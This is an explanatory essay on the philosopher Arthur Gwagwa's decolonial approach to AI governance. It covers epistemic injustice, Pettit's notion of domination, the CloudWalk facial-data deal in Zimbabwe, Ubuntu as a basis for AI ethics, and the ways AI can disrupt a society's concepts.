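# Arthur Gwagwa on decolonial AI governance and epistemic justice

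## Who is Arthur Gwagwa, and which ideas does his work build on?

Arthur Gwagwa is a lawyer and philosopher who writes about how artificial intelligence affects African societies. He received his doctorate from Utrecht University in the Netherlands in December 2024, after years of work on internet censorship and digital rights in Africa. He focuses on AI governance, meaning the laws, technical standards and international agreements on how people build and use AI. The United States, the European Union and China write the most influential of these rules. Gwagwa argues that this gives outsiders a power over Africans that Africans do not control, and that this power affects the values and concepts people reason with, as well as markets and infrastructure.

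Gwagwa's work is usually described with the terms "decolonial" and "epistemic justice." Decolonial thinkers trace present inequalities to colonial rule and want to undo what remains of it. Epistemic justice is the fair treatment of people as knowers, which covers whose word counts and whose ideas become part of shared knowledge. Gwagwa combines both with a theory of freedom from political philosophy.

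### From censorship to AI

Gwagwa was a lawyer before he turned to philosophy. According to *Arthur Gwagwa* (2016), a profile by CIPESA, an organisation that works on internet policy in Africa, he had qualified as an advocate of the Supreme Court in Zimbabwe and as a solicitor in England and Wales. His background was in human rights and refugee law. At the time he held a fellowship at Strathmore University in Kenya, funded by the Open Technology Fund, which supports internet freedom projects. He studied "information controls", the means by which states limit what people can read and say online. He compared these controls in Djibouti, Kenya, Zimbabwe, Zambia and Swaziland (now Eswatini), and looked at how norms and technology spread to those countries from Iran, China and Russia.

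Gwagwa also worked on practical projects in these years. The Open Technology Fund says he began working with it in 2015 and mentions campaigns to teach people about censorship and about circumvention tools (software for reaching blocked sites). RightsCon's conference profile, *Arthur Gwagwa*, describes a study of cyber threats, including blocked web pages and phishing, around elections in Ethiopia, Rwanda, Nigeria, Kenya, Cameroon, Zimbabwe and South Sudan. Gwagwa wrote *What Zimbabwe’s Cybersecurity Ministry Says About Human Rights in the Country* with Jeffrey Smith, who ran Vanguard Africa, a nonprofit that supports free elections. It discusses the complaint that a new ministry cared more about seditious speech than about hackers. MISA's *Change Makers* adds that Gwagwa helped support grassroots internet freedom groups through work in philanthropy.

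Gwagwa's digital rights work criticised governments that censor their own citizens and foreign states that supply the tools and set the example. He returns to both in his dissertation, *Re-imagining African Unity in a Digitally Interdependent World* (2024). In its abstract, he criticises African leaders who use appeals to unity to keep power and suppress human rights, sometimes in alignment with China and Russia. The foreign powers in the 2016 project were authoritarian exporters, and the dissertation adds the United States and the European Union. He still criticises African governments too, so his work is not simply a case for Africa against the West.

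### Utrecht and the ESDiT programme

Gwagwa did his doctoral research within Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), according to his own summary of *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (2022). Philip Brey of the University of Twente leads ESDiT, a ten-year Dutch research programme that TU Eindhoven's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)* dates from January 2019 to December 2028. The Dutch education ministry's Gravitation scheme gave it €17.9 million, as Daily Nous' *Philosophers Win €17.9 Million Grant for Study of the Ethics* (2019) reported. It was the first philosophy project to win money from that scheme, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. The University of Illinois puts the combined budget at €27 million, with seven Dutch institutions and more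 than sixty researchers taking part.

The ESDiT programme starts from the idea that some technologies both raise new moral problems and unsettle the concepts people would use to think about them, which it calls conceptual disruption. An artificial womb, for instance, may change what people mean by motherhood. That example comes from a 2023 introductory book on the field, and Utrecht University's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* lists Gwagwa among the book's contributors. Jeroen Hopster, one of the book's editors, supervised Gwagwa's dissertation with Joel Anderson and Dorothea Gädeke. Hopster also published his own article on socially disruptive technologies and epistemic injustice in 2024, so people around Gwagwa at Utrecht were already discussing the connection between the two topics.

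The main texts, in order:

- 2021: a paper on Africa's contribution to an intercultural turn in the ethics of technology.
- 2022: Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, bring a southern African ethic of relations between persons into AI ethics.
- 2023: Gwagwa and Townsend, in *Re-imagining Africa’s sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world*, ask what self-determination can mean for countries that depend on foreign digital systems.
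- June 2024: Gwagwa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a Chatham House collection of nine essays, argues that AI systems must embed the values of the historically oppressed.
- November 2024: Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, propose two principles for the UN's agreement on digital cooperation.
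- December 2024: the dissertation, on African unity as a defence against digital domination.

Three of these are joint work, though other sources sometimes leave out the co-authors. Gwagwa wrote the Ubuntu paper with Emre Kazim and Airlie Hilliard, but the publication list for the podcast *A new digital responsibility* credits Gwagwa alone. Beverley Townsend co-wrote the 2023 essay, but Utrecht University's notice about it, *A manifesto for African digital sovereignty*, doesn't mention Townsend. Gwagwa and Thomas Mollema, also at Utrecht, both developed the ideas for the Compact paper and wrote the first draft, which Mollema revised and Gwagwa supervised. The journal *Patterns* published that paper on 8 November 2024, after the UN had adopted the Compact in September, but the text still treats the agreement as forthcoming. It therefore offers advice to the negotiators rather than an assessment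 of the final agreement.

### Decolonial thought

Colonial rule ended in most African countries between the 1950s and the 1970s, but decolonial thinkers hold that its ordering of power and knowledge persisted. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called this the "coloniality of power", and the Argentine theorist Walter Mignolo developed the idea. In their view, as Data-Pop Alliance's *The Return of East India Companies* summarizes it, modernity and coloniality are two aspects of one phenomenon, so colonial hierarchy is part of how the modern world came about.

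Suppose a farmer in a country that has been independent for sixty years goes to court over a dispute with a neighbour about a field. The judge, lawyers and clerk are all fellow citizens, but the court works in the former colonial language and applies a land law that the colonial government drafted. The farmer needs an interpreter to follow an argument about his or her own land. Custom that everyone in the village knows has no standing unless someone can restate it in the court's terms. The old colonial ranking of languages and kinds of knowledge still determines what happens, even though no foreigner is giving orders.

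The claim is historical, which limits where it applies. In an account from the University of Hildesheim (2025), one philosopher illustrates the limit by imagining that nobody had ever colonised Africa. African philosophers would still ask how to do philosophy in their own languages, but the word "decolonisation" would have nothing to refer to. The same test works for AI. A small European country with no colonial past may also find that foreign chatbots handle its language badly, so Africa's complaint is decolonial only if it includes something that this country's complaint lacks.

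Gwagwa and Mollema argue from history that colonial powers, by imposing their culture and customs on the people they ruled, pushed aside local concepts, including concepts of how to make rules. Rules imported today therefore reach places where local concepts have already been displaced. Gwagwa and Mollema call the comparison between exporting AI laws and colonialism an insightful metaphor rather than saying that the export is colonialism. Mollema had argued the same about the phrase "AI colonialism" in a master's thesis. This claim is weaker than the vocabulary of the debate suggests, and easier to defend. It also means that calling an AI system or a law "colonial" is not enough to show that it does wrong. To explain the wrong, Gwagwa draws on two philosophers who were not writing about colonialism in particular.

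### Epistemic injustice

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker set out the idea in the 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. An epistemic injustice wrongs people as knowers, and Fricker describes two forms.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility. A woman tells a mechanic that her brakes grind on hills, and the mechanic says it's nothing. When her brother reports the same noise the next day, the mechanic lifts the car. The woman may be harmed by driving home on bad brakes, and she is also harmed because the mechanic treated her as a worse source of knowledge than she was.

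Hermeneutical injustice arises before anyone speaks, when some part of a person's experience is, in Fricker's words, "obscured from collective understanding owing to hermeneutical marginalization". Her best-known example is sexual harassment. Until women in the United States put that term into circulation in the 1970s, an office worker whose boss kept touching her had words like "flirting" to describe it, which made her look humourless for minding. The injustice didn't require anyone to disbelieve her, because both she and the people she might have told lacked the concept.

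A missing concept is an injustice only when the gap has a social cause. Someone with an illness that no doctor has yet identified cannot explain what is happening to them, but that is bad luck. In the harassment case, women lacked the concept because they had little part in law, journalism and politics, where a society settles much of its shared vocabulary. Anyone who applies Fricker to AI has to show both that people lack the means to make sense of something important in their lives and that they lack them because others shut them out.

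Gwagwa and Mollema use the term "hermeneutical injustice" more loosely than Fricker does. They first describe it as the disqualification of persons as knowers, a description that in Fricker covers every kind of epistemic injustice. They also extend epistemic injustice to include cultural imposition. Some of their examples, such as an AI system that cannot interpret indigenous concepts, fit Fricker's narrower sense fairly well. Others look like testimonial injustice, which concerns who gets believed. For example, quoting Mollema's thesis, they say that language models collect a surplus of credibility and leave users, especially non-Western ones, with a deficit. Researchers could test that claim by observing whether users defer to a chatbot on matters they know better, but showing that a shared concept is missing takes a different kind of inquiry.

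Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, traces such injustice to systems that automate testimonial prejudice, models too opaque to question, false statements that distort users' beliefs, and the exclusion of the global South from AI governance.

### Domination

The theory of freedom comes from Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher who revived the republican tradition (no relation to the American party). Contrary to a common view, Pettit thinks people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. They are unfree if they are subject to a power to interfere that they do not control, a condition he calls domination. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind owner lets him come and go and never hits him. The man is still not free, because the owner could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him.

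A milder case is the tenant whose landlord can end the lease at will. The landlord is friendly and has never made a threat, but the tenant still laughs at the landlord's jokes and puts off asking about the boiler.

The theory also allows for interference without domination. A speed limit interferes with drivers, but it does not dominate them if citizens can contest the law and vote out the people who made it. In AI governance, a strict rule that Africans share control over may therefore leave them freer than a generous one from Brussels or Washington that they cannot change.

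Gwagwa and Mollema take from Pettit the notion of a choice set, the options open to a person or group. They use it to argue that people can be dominated without noticing that their options have narrowed. They call a deliberate restriction of options a violation and an accidental one a vitiation, and they count both as routes to domination.

Pettit might not agree. He ties domination to the will of another agent, and treats a vitiation as a loss of options that puts nobody under anyone's will. If a company never considers speakers of Shona, one of Zimbabwe's main languages, and releases a product that is useless to them, they lose out, but the neglect alone does not make the company their master. The kind-master example gives Gwagwa a better argument. If a country's schools and clinics come to depend on the company's systems, the company can alter or withdraw those systems whenever it likes.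 It has that power whether it is careless or well-meaning, and no one has to prove that it has restricted anything yet.

### From armies to chatbots

Technology served domination in Africa long before AI. *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (University of Cape Town, 2026) calls it the primary tool of domination, beginning with the military hardware of conquest. Unlike conquest, though, a chatbot isn't forced on a student in Harare. Gwagwa and Mollema respond with an economic argument that Western systems may become unavoidable for taking part in public life, while the cost of building a local alternative keeps most countries from trying. If they are right, the student chooses freely but has few alternatives.

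Domination is harder to establish with concepts than with technology. A company can switch off a chatbot, but nobody owns the concept of individual autonomy or can stop a person from using it. The dissertation's abstract refers to "the arbitrary power of foreign algorithms and data systems", and on Pettit's account such power has to belong to someone, a firm or a state, who could use it differently. When a way of thinking spreads through millions of conversations, it is much less clear who holds this power. Gwagwa needs to explain whether one society can dominate another through both the technology and the concepts that the other has to use.

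## What does he object to in data extraction and universal AI ethics?

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard argue in their 2022 paper that Africa supplies two raw materials for AI, Congolese cobalt and data about Africans, but that Africans have almost no say in what companies build from either. They see this as the latest stage in a history that began with the slave trade, in which African labour and resources fed European markets and each industrial revolution enriched others.

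Cobalt and data are less alike than the comparison suggests. Congo no longer has the cobalt it exports (most of which goes into batteries, though the paper mentions chips), but a government that sends a million photographs abroad can keep copies. It loses control over how the recipient uses them, and probably some bargaining power. The people in the photographs may lose more, because they can't change their faces as they would a stolen password.

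Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard also object that AI developers have too little data about Africans. They divide the people AI serves badly into three groups. The uncounted are in no database. In *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, Baker describes people who went without proper identity documents in 2019 because they couldn't afford to correct a mistake on a birth certificate. The unaccounted appear only in part, like a trader who shares one phone with two relatives. The discounted are in the databases but have too little money to interest companies or governments.

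These complaints are in tension. If a face recognition system fails on dark skin, the usual fix is to photograph more dark-skinned people, which is also what a data extractor wants to do. The paper is consistent only if its real concern is control. Africans may reasonably want to be in the data only when they set the terms.

### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

In the 2024 Chatham House essay, Gwagwa writes that China collects African biometric data because its training datasets lack black faces. He gives no footnote for this claim, but he had earlier written about a likely example.

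In March 2018 CloudWalk, a facial recognition company in Guangzhou, announced an agreement with Zimbabwe covering finance, airports and public security (Marbridge Daily, *CloudWalk to Provide AI Tech and Equipment for Zimbabwe's Finance, Security Industries*, 2018). That May, MISA Zimbabwe complained in *Facial recognition technology and privacy rights* (2018) that details of the government's new agreements with China were still "sketchy". In *Exporting Repression?*, Gwagwa and Garbe described the CloudWalk deal as an exchange in which Chinese companies would train their algorithms on African faces and Zimbabwe would get new tools for watching its population.

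The terms do seem to have included facial images. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, published when the US restricted investment in CloudWalk in 2021, Zimbabwe had to send images to the company's offices in China so that the software could learn to handle different skin colours. The US government, as a rival of China, had reasons to publicise this. But Shingi Magada, a consultant who helped broker the deal, gave a similar account in Prasso's *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain* (2019). "We were just giving away our data," Magada said. When the government learned that the data would go to China, it asked for a discount, and the project stalled.

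It is much less clear that any face data reached China. Travers, in *Algorithmic Coloniality?*, cites press reports and states that Zimbabwe handed over huge amounts of biometric data, but admits that the status of the deal is uncertain. Zheng, in *Capturing the Face*, traces the claim to a 2018 interview that a CloudWalk director gave to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which later deleted it. Travers reads that interview as describing work on data supplied by Zimbabwe. But Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, a summary from the same month, reported that CloudWalk was training on faces it had collected itself while it waited for Zimbabwe's database. Four years later, the opening of Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* described the company, despite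 the headline, as only "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters.

There is good evidence that Zimbabwe agreed to send facial data, but only weak evidence that it did so. This case therefore does not fully support Gwagwa's present-tense claim that "China collects" such data.

The agreement can be wrong even if nobody carried it out. According to Travers, the government signed without consulting the public or asking parliament. The government's objection was to the price. When Baker's colleagues interviewed farmworkers about official ID schemes, the farmworkers explained why they cooperated with a state they distrusted: "We just give them our data for survival."

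### Does the word "colonialism" fit?

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias defend using the word "colonialism" in close to its literal sense. They distinguish colonialism's function, appropriating resources on a huge scale, from the violence colonisers used to achieve it. Technology companies now appropriate the details of daily life under terms of service that hardly anyone reads, so on this view they perform the same function by milder means. But companies do this to teenagers in Ohio as well as in Harare, so the theory doesn't identify what is distinctive about Africa's complaint.

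Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) is closer to his purpose. Birhane argues that governments drove the old colonialism and that corporations drive the new one, bringing ready-made "solutions" and leaving African countries dependent on software that others own. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard adopt this contrast. It fits Facebook better than CloudWalk, because the local government of Guangzhou helped CloudWalk with its agreement. However, Jili's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (2022) finds no robust evidence for the common claim that Beijing coordinates such exports.

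Critics object that this vocabulary blurs conquest and commerce. The British South Africa Company took what is now Zimbabwe by force in the 1890s, and in 1898 the colonial authorities hanged the spirit medium Nehanda Charwe Nyakasikana after an uprising. In 2018 Zimbabwe's government asked for a discount and heard a competing offer from another Chinese firm, Hikvision, which a colony could not have done. Defenders of the word can point out that commerce has turned into conquest before, since the British South Africa Company was a business with shareholders. That precedent is a reason to watch what dependence leads to, but it doesn't show that every bad contract amounts to conquest.

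The word also draws attention away from African governments. Zheng warns that calling all such deals neo-colonial would hide the difference between contracts that Africans initiated, as in Kenya, and purchases forced by debt, as in Mauritius. In Zimbabwe, Travers' interviewees described a ruling party that uses surveillance against the opposition and against its own internal rivals. Harare residents who walk past a camera are subject to a power they don't control, but much of that power belongs to the Zimbabwean state.

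"Extraction" is the more useful word because it can be tested against particular deals. Zheng compares CloudWalk with Transsion, a Chinese phone maker that had over 30% of the African smartphone market by 2018. Transsion reportedly analysed several million photographs of dark-skinned Africans to improve its cameras. Its customers had little control over this, but they got a camera that worked for them, so the charge of extraction only half applies. Even then, reviewers found that the phone's "beauty" setting slightly lightened their skin. More data had improved the camera without giving Africans a say in what the engineers considered a good picture.

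### The case against universal principles

Gwagwa makes a similar complaint about AI ethics. Companies, governments and research institutes have published dozens of lists of principles for everyone to follow. The argument in the 2022 paper has three steps.

The argument begins with a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. They found that the guidelines were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed deeply about what these words mean, why they matter and how to apply them. For example, a bank and a borrower can both favour "fair" lending. The bank may mean that equal credit scores should get equal terms, while the borrower may mean that a family whom the colonial state barred from owning land should get some help now.

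The next issue is who wrote the guidelines. Most came from the United States, the European Union and other rich places, while African and South American countries took part only through international organisations. In a more recent review, *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, Moletsane (2026) still finds that governance frameworks come largely from North America and Europe, and increasingly from Asia.

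Finally, many of the lists were influenced by Western medical ethics, which treats autonomy as an individual's right to decide without undue pressure. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard argue that this view of autonomy may clash with African traditions in which people make important decisions together.

The steps support different conclusions. Disagreement over meaning shows that the principles are thin, which is a problem everywhere, not only in Africa. Western authorship shows that Africans had no say, which is a real complaint about procedure, but a principle can be sound whoever wrote it. Only the clash over autonomy could show that a principle is wrong for Africa, and autonomy isn't among the five principles on which Jobin and colleagues found agreement. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard take it from the four principles of medical ethics. They also note that AI4People, a European group, already interprets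 justice to include using AI to right past wrongs, which counts against blaming Western values as such. Gwagwa and his co-authors object that the wealth from AI still goes to a few rich countries, which is a failure to act on a value that both sides hold.

### What Ubuntu is supposed to add

Ubuntu is usually summed up in the saying "a person is a person through other persons." As a moral idea, this means that people become persons in the full sense by how they treat others, so a rich man who ignores his hungry neighbours has fallen short as a person.

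The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, on whom Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard rely, has turned the saying into a theory. He argues that an action is right insofar as it respects communal relationships, which have two parts. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other and care how the others are doing. Metz's theory differs from utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total good. A utilitarian adviser might tell a woman to send her savings to strangers who need the money more than her ageing father does. Metz thinks the relationship itself gives her a reason to help her father first.

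Ubuntu has a modest role in the 2022 paper. It is meant to guide how people apply the shared principles, not to replace them. According to the paper, Ubuntu can do this because it covers the virtues people need, the procedures they follow and the outcomes they aim for. Suppose a company wants to train a farming model on records from smallholders and promises to be fair. Under Ubuntu, the company would meet the farmers before designing the product, look for terms that all of them can accept, and share what it earns.

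The paper is somewhat inconsistent about universal principles. It calls the willingness to look for them "neither healthy nor efficient" while billions of people have no part in framing them, but elsewhere it compares Ubuntu to the golden rule, found in many cultures, and recommends it to the whole world. The Chatham House essay also supports universal rules, provided that formerly colonised peoples help write them. Gwagwa therefore objects to how some principles came to count as universal, rather than taking the relativist view that each culture is right by its own standards.

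### Consent in a village

Suppose a village of 200 adults has a clinic, and a company offers to pay for its patient records to train a diagnostic model.

If autonomy is understood as individual, a nurse explains the project to each adult and asks for a signature. Of the adults asked, 180 sign and one woman, Rudo, refuses, so the nurse leaves her record out. By the usual standards of research ethics, everyone has been treated properly. But the model can still learn from the other 180 records that people in this village often carry a gene for sickle-cell disease. If an insurer later raises prices for everyone in the village, Rudo pays more too, even though she refused to share her data.

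A relational reading starts from the fact that the records describe a group, so the village meets before anyone signs. People ask who will own the model, whether the clinic can use it, and whether the company may sell it to insurers. They may demand a ban on such sales, which no single patient could have negotiated. Each adult then decides, after hearing the neighbours' worries and the company's presentation.

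The Nigerian philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe, quoted in the 2022 paper, describes autonomy as something the community supports by helping and guiding a person "to choose freely the requisite goods for achieving one's life plan". If each person must choose freely, a chief can't sign for everyone. Sábëlo Mhlambi and Simona Tiribelli, in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), add that the liberal picture of a rational, self-determining individual misses many ways in which AI can damage people's autonomy, especially where colonial rule left them poor or marginalized. In the village, it therefore matters what pressures people were under when they agreed. If the company's payment is the only thing keeping the clinic open, the 180 signatures are weak evidence of free choice.

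A good medical ethicist would worry about that pressure too, since the individual standard also excludes undue influence. The relational reading adds the meeting and the power to set terms for the group. Some communities already set such terms. San leaders in southern Africa objected after geneticists published the genomes of several San men in 2010 without consulting the community. In 2017, San groups in South Africa issued a research code that requires outsiders to go through the San Council.

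### Rules from Brussels

The EU sells Africa less AI than the United States or China does, but it writes rules that others follow. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels Effect. A company that must obey EU law in Europe may find it cheaper to apply the same rules everywhere, and governments may copy EU law into their own.

Gwagwa calls the EU's approach an "unwelcome imposition of values" and a form of domination based on paternalism. The EU approved its AI Act in May 2024, and he expects African states to comply without the EU forcing them, in order to reach European markets, as some did with earlier rules on cyber governance.

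Data protection law gives Gwagwa's prediction some support. Kenya's 2019 data protection act closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and there is a commercial reason to do so. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose laws it judges adequate, which would help a Nairobi firm that handles customer records for German clients. The EU's AI Act has no similar incentive. A Kenyan company that sells a hiring system in Germany has to comply with the AI Act whatever Kenyan law requires, so Kenya gains little market access by copying it. The prediction is therefore more plausible as a claim about how African exporters will behave than about which laws African parliaments will pass.

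Zimbabwe had not copied the act by September 2025. It had no AI law, policy or strategy, and its 2021 data protection act did not explicitly deal with AI, according to Msonza (2025) in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*. Zimbabwe's case doesn't settle the matter for the whole continent. But some activists in the region have wanted European-style rules as a defence against their own governments. Msonza recommends audits, transparency and human rights assessments for "high-risk" systems, which resemble what the EU requires, because the Zimbabwean state has a record of surveillance and internet shutdowns. In Zambia, Prasso reported, a bloggers' group urged its government to follow European standards on cyber law for much the same reason.

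"Paternalism" is also an odd name for what Gwagwa objects to, because a paternalist restricts people for their own good. In the same essay, he writes that the EU designed its rules to protect European markets and global dominance, which would be self-interest. He also applies the word to China's collection of data on African faces, though the collectors seem to have had only their own good in mind.

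The charge works better as one of domination in Pettit's sense, since the EU can amend the AI Act without asking the Kenyan exporter who has to follow it. But control comes in degrees, as Gwagwa and Garbe once recognised. They recalled that after Kenya's 2017 election, the opposition leader Raila Odinga complained to the French government about a French company's results system, and the company agreed to an outside audit. They expected the Chinese company CloudWalk to be much harder to hold to account. The 2024 essay partly blurs this difference by treating American and Chinese AI as "a similar force of foreign technology".

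### Objections to Ubuntu

Africa has more than fifty states and well over a thousand languages, so it is fair to ask whose values "African values" are. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard report this objection and attribute it to a "neoliberal divisive agenda" meant to keep Africans from acting together. The objection could be right even if some people raise it for that reason. Their paper also contains a better reply. They describe Ubuntu as the morality of Africa "or at least" of southern Africa, and they report a workshop in Ghana where participants wanted African countries to define their own values in light of local cultures and religions. Ubuntu would then be one contribution among several, and Senegal or Ethiopia could offer something else, but Gwagwa could no longer use Ubuntu to speak for the continent.

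Others think Ubuntu is too vague to guide anyone. The word is popular in speeches and corporate mission statements, and it is also the name of a computer operating system. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi went further in *The end of ubuntu* (2013), arguing that the idea belonged to small communities that have mostly disappeared and that political elites revived it for their own purposes. Metz replied the following year. His theory is at least definite enough to apply to a company, by asking whether it treats farmers as partners in a shared project and cares how they fare. Ubuntu is also not unusually vague, given what Jobin and colleagues found about "fairness". But the 2022 paper often describes Ubuntu only as generosity, hospitality, compassion and friendliness, and an engineer could agree to all four without changing any code. The village meeting answers the criticism better,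 because it gives the company something to do that it would not otherwise have done.

The most serious worry is about people who disagree with their community. Gwagwa concedes that communal values have "downsides" without naming any, and the 2022 paper mentions a view on which individuals must subject themselves to the community to qualify as persons. Baker's account of Zimbabwe describes dangers from within the community. Before the 2018 election, ruling party officials and traditional leaders reportedly recorded the serial numbers on the registration slips of 31% of voters, which the electoral commission later condemned. Gay and transgender people and people living with HIV told the researchers that they feared what churches, police and officials might do with their data.

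Metz can reply that a chief who frightens people into agreeing has damaged the relationship that Ubuntu values, because people who share a project don't coerce each other into it. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye likewise defended a moderate communitarianism in which the community must respect individual rights. Both replies require that, even if the village meeting sets terms for the company, Rudo can keep her record out without her neighbours learning that she refused. Relational consent is therefore safe only if it includes this familiar liberal right of the individual.

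## How can technology disrupt a society's concepts, and is that an injustice?

Gwagwa also argues that AI can damage a society's concepts, making it harder for people to say in their own terms what has gone wrong. This differs from the case of a farmer who calls a data contract unfair, because the farmer already has a concept of fairness to appeal to. The idea that technology can disrupt concepts comes from the ESDiT programme, whose standard example is a piece of hospital equipment.

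### The ventilator and the meaning of death

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the 2023 ESDiT book, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues define conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may lead people to revise it. Until the mid-twentieth century, a dying person's heart, lungs and brain stopped working at about the same time, and doctors rarely had to decide which of them mattered for death. Mechanical ventilators made it possible for a patient to have a beating heart but no brain activity, and surgeons who wanted organs for transplant needed to know whether that patient was dead. In 1968, a Harvard committee proposed a new concept, "brain death".

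Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish three ways technology can disrupt concepts. In a conceptual gap, people have no adequate concept for something new. For example, many people get upset when someone kicks a humanoid robot, which seems to be neither a person nor an ordinary machine. In an overlap, two conflicting concepts apply to the same thing, as when a genetically modified tomato is both natural and artificial. In a misalignment, a concept no longer fits people's values or their other concepts. For example, people usually hold someone responsible only for what they control. If a military drone picks its own target and hits civilians by mistake, that rule may imply that nobody is responsible, which many people find unacceptable.

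### Whose concepts?

How a technology disrupts a society depends on the concepts that society already has. Ventilators also reached Japan, where many people doubted that a warm body could be a corpse. Japanese law recognised brain death only in 1997, and then only for organ donors.

Philosophers of technology have too often started from their own society's concepts, according to van de Poel and colleagues. Elena Ziliotti, who wrote that part of the chapter, recommends two ways to do better, one of which is to use another culture's experience to see how large a disruption is. In many African countries, citizens argue about politics on foreign-owned platforms that national institutions can barely hold in check. A philosopher who looked only at Europe might not think to ask whether that is still a "public sphere" belonging to the people who are meant to govern themselves.

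The other way is to ask how technology affects concepts outside the Western tradition. If people become persons through relations with others, as Ubuntu holds, a robot that replaces a grandmother's company may hinder a child's moral growth, even if the child enjoys it. Gwagwa contributed to both later chapters that develop these examples, and his 2021 paper had already discussed Africa's role in such an intercultural turn.

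This approach can reinforce the division it is meant to overcome. CASTAC (2026), a group of anthropologists who study technology, quotes a warning that categories such as African and Western are "the same dualisms that drove the colonial conquest". A teenager in Harare who speaks Shona at home, does homework in English and sings in a Pentecostal choir doesn't keep three separate sets of concepts.

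One technology can also affect groups in different ways, which the ESDiT researchers call differential disruption. Their example is lending software that does the most harm to people who were already badly off. Gwagwa and Mollema apply the idea to knowledge. They expect AI to be more disruptive in the global South than the North, because the people who write the world's rules have long ignored the South's concepts.

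### Making a concept too expensive

Gwagwa and Mollema claim that AI can put a people's own concepts out of reach "by making them too costly to employ", even if nobody bans the words for them. Colonial schools did this more openly. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o recalled in *Decolonising the Mind* (1986) that teachers caned children they caught speaking Gikuyu, or made them wear a metal plate with words such as "I am a donkey".

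The paper draws on two African philosophers to explain how colonial rule affected thought. Kwasi Wiredu of Ghana argued that Africans educated in English or French had absorbed assumptions from those languages without examining them. A philosophy student who works in English learns to ask how an immaterial mind can move a physical body. Wiredu noted that the nearest Akan word for mind, *adwene*, refers to the capacity to think rather than to a thing, so the puzzle is hard even to state in Akan. His "conceptual decolonisation" meant thinking such problems through in an African language before reaching a conclusion, which might still be the same as Descartes's.

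Carman (2016), in *A defence of Wiredu’s project of conceptual decolonisation*, presents this as a moderate alternative to destroying colonial concepts altogether. Sanya Osha considers it too moderate. According to a reply in The Elephant, Osha thinks Wiredu remains captive to the Western canon.

Gwagwa and Mollema take the phrase "conceptual adjustment program" from the other philosopher, Uchenna Okeja, to describe what colonial rule did to local concepts of rule-making. The phrase echoes the structural adjustment programmes that the IMF and the World Bank attached to loans in the 1980s. At a 2019 seminar reported by STIAS, a research institute in Stellenbosch, Okeja traced Africa's political troubles to a "crisis of meaning". But he holds that concepts change in every developing society. In a talk for HUMA, a humanities institute in Cape Town, he argued that "conceptual creativity" is a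 better name for the right response than Wiredu's term.

Wiredu's career suggests that a concept can become harder to use without being lost. He studied in English, took a degree at Oxford, and could still explain what *adwene* means. In *Against Decolonisation*, Taiwo (2022) argues that the colonised never accepted the coloniser's picture of them as less than human, so he is wary of explaining their later choices by that picture. On this view, some Africans may use an imported concept because they examined it and found it useful.

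### An invented clinic

A made-up case that uses a real Shona concept helps test the 2024 paper's account of the problem. A clinic in eastern Zimbabwe uses an American company's chatbot to take patients' histories and suggest diagnoses. A patient named Tendai tells the nurse that she has *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", and that her heart has been painful since her son lost his job in Johannesburg. Shona speakers use the word both for a kind of distress and for the cause of other troubles. The chatbot works in English and returns "generalized anxiety disorder".

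Gwagwa and Mollema describe two ways this can lead to hermeneutical injustice. The first is through law, because rules exported from the EU, the United States or China contain standards for what counts as justified knowledge. If Zimbabwe copied a rule that medical software must use an international list of diagnoses, a Harare company's tool for recognising *kufungisisa* might never get a licence, however well it worked. The second is through the conversation itself. The chatbot presents one outlook as simply correct, the nurse can't see how it reached its answer, and Tendai goes home thinking she had used the wrong word.

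The paper also lists three forms of domination, and the clinic could suffer all of them.

- **Control over design.** The company decides what the chatbot asks. One Monday the nurse finds that an update has removed the box for the patient's own words. Gwagwa and Mollema call this digital domination, a term they take from the political theorist Uğur Aytaç.
- **Dependence.** The health ministry starts to require the chatbot's records before it sends medicines. Nobody in Zimbabwe can afford to build a rival, so the clinic has to keep using it.
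- **Loss of concepts.** With sixty patients waiting, the nurse can spend ten minutes explaining *kufungisisa* to the software, or type "anxiety" and get a prescription. She types "anxiety", and a trainee who watches her never learns to ask about anything else.

The clinic has little in common with the ventilator case. It involves an overlap between concepts rather than a gap in Tendai's language. Two concepts apply to the same distress, and the software determines which one counts. In *Socially disruptive technologies and epistemic injustice*, Hopster (2024) argues that overlaps and misalignments can marginalise people just as gaps can. He adds that technology may control people's access to concepts as well as disrupting the concepts themselves.

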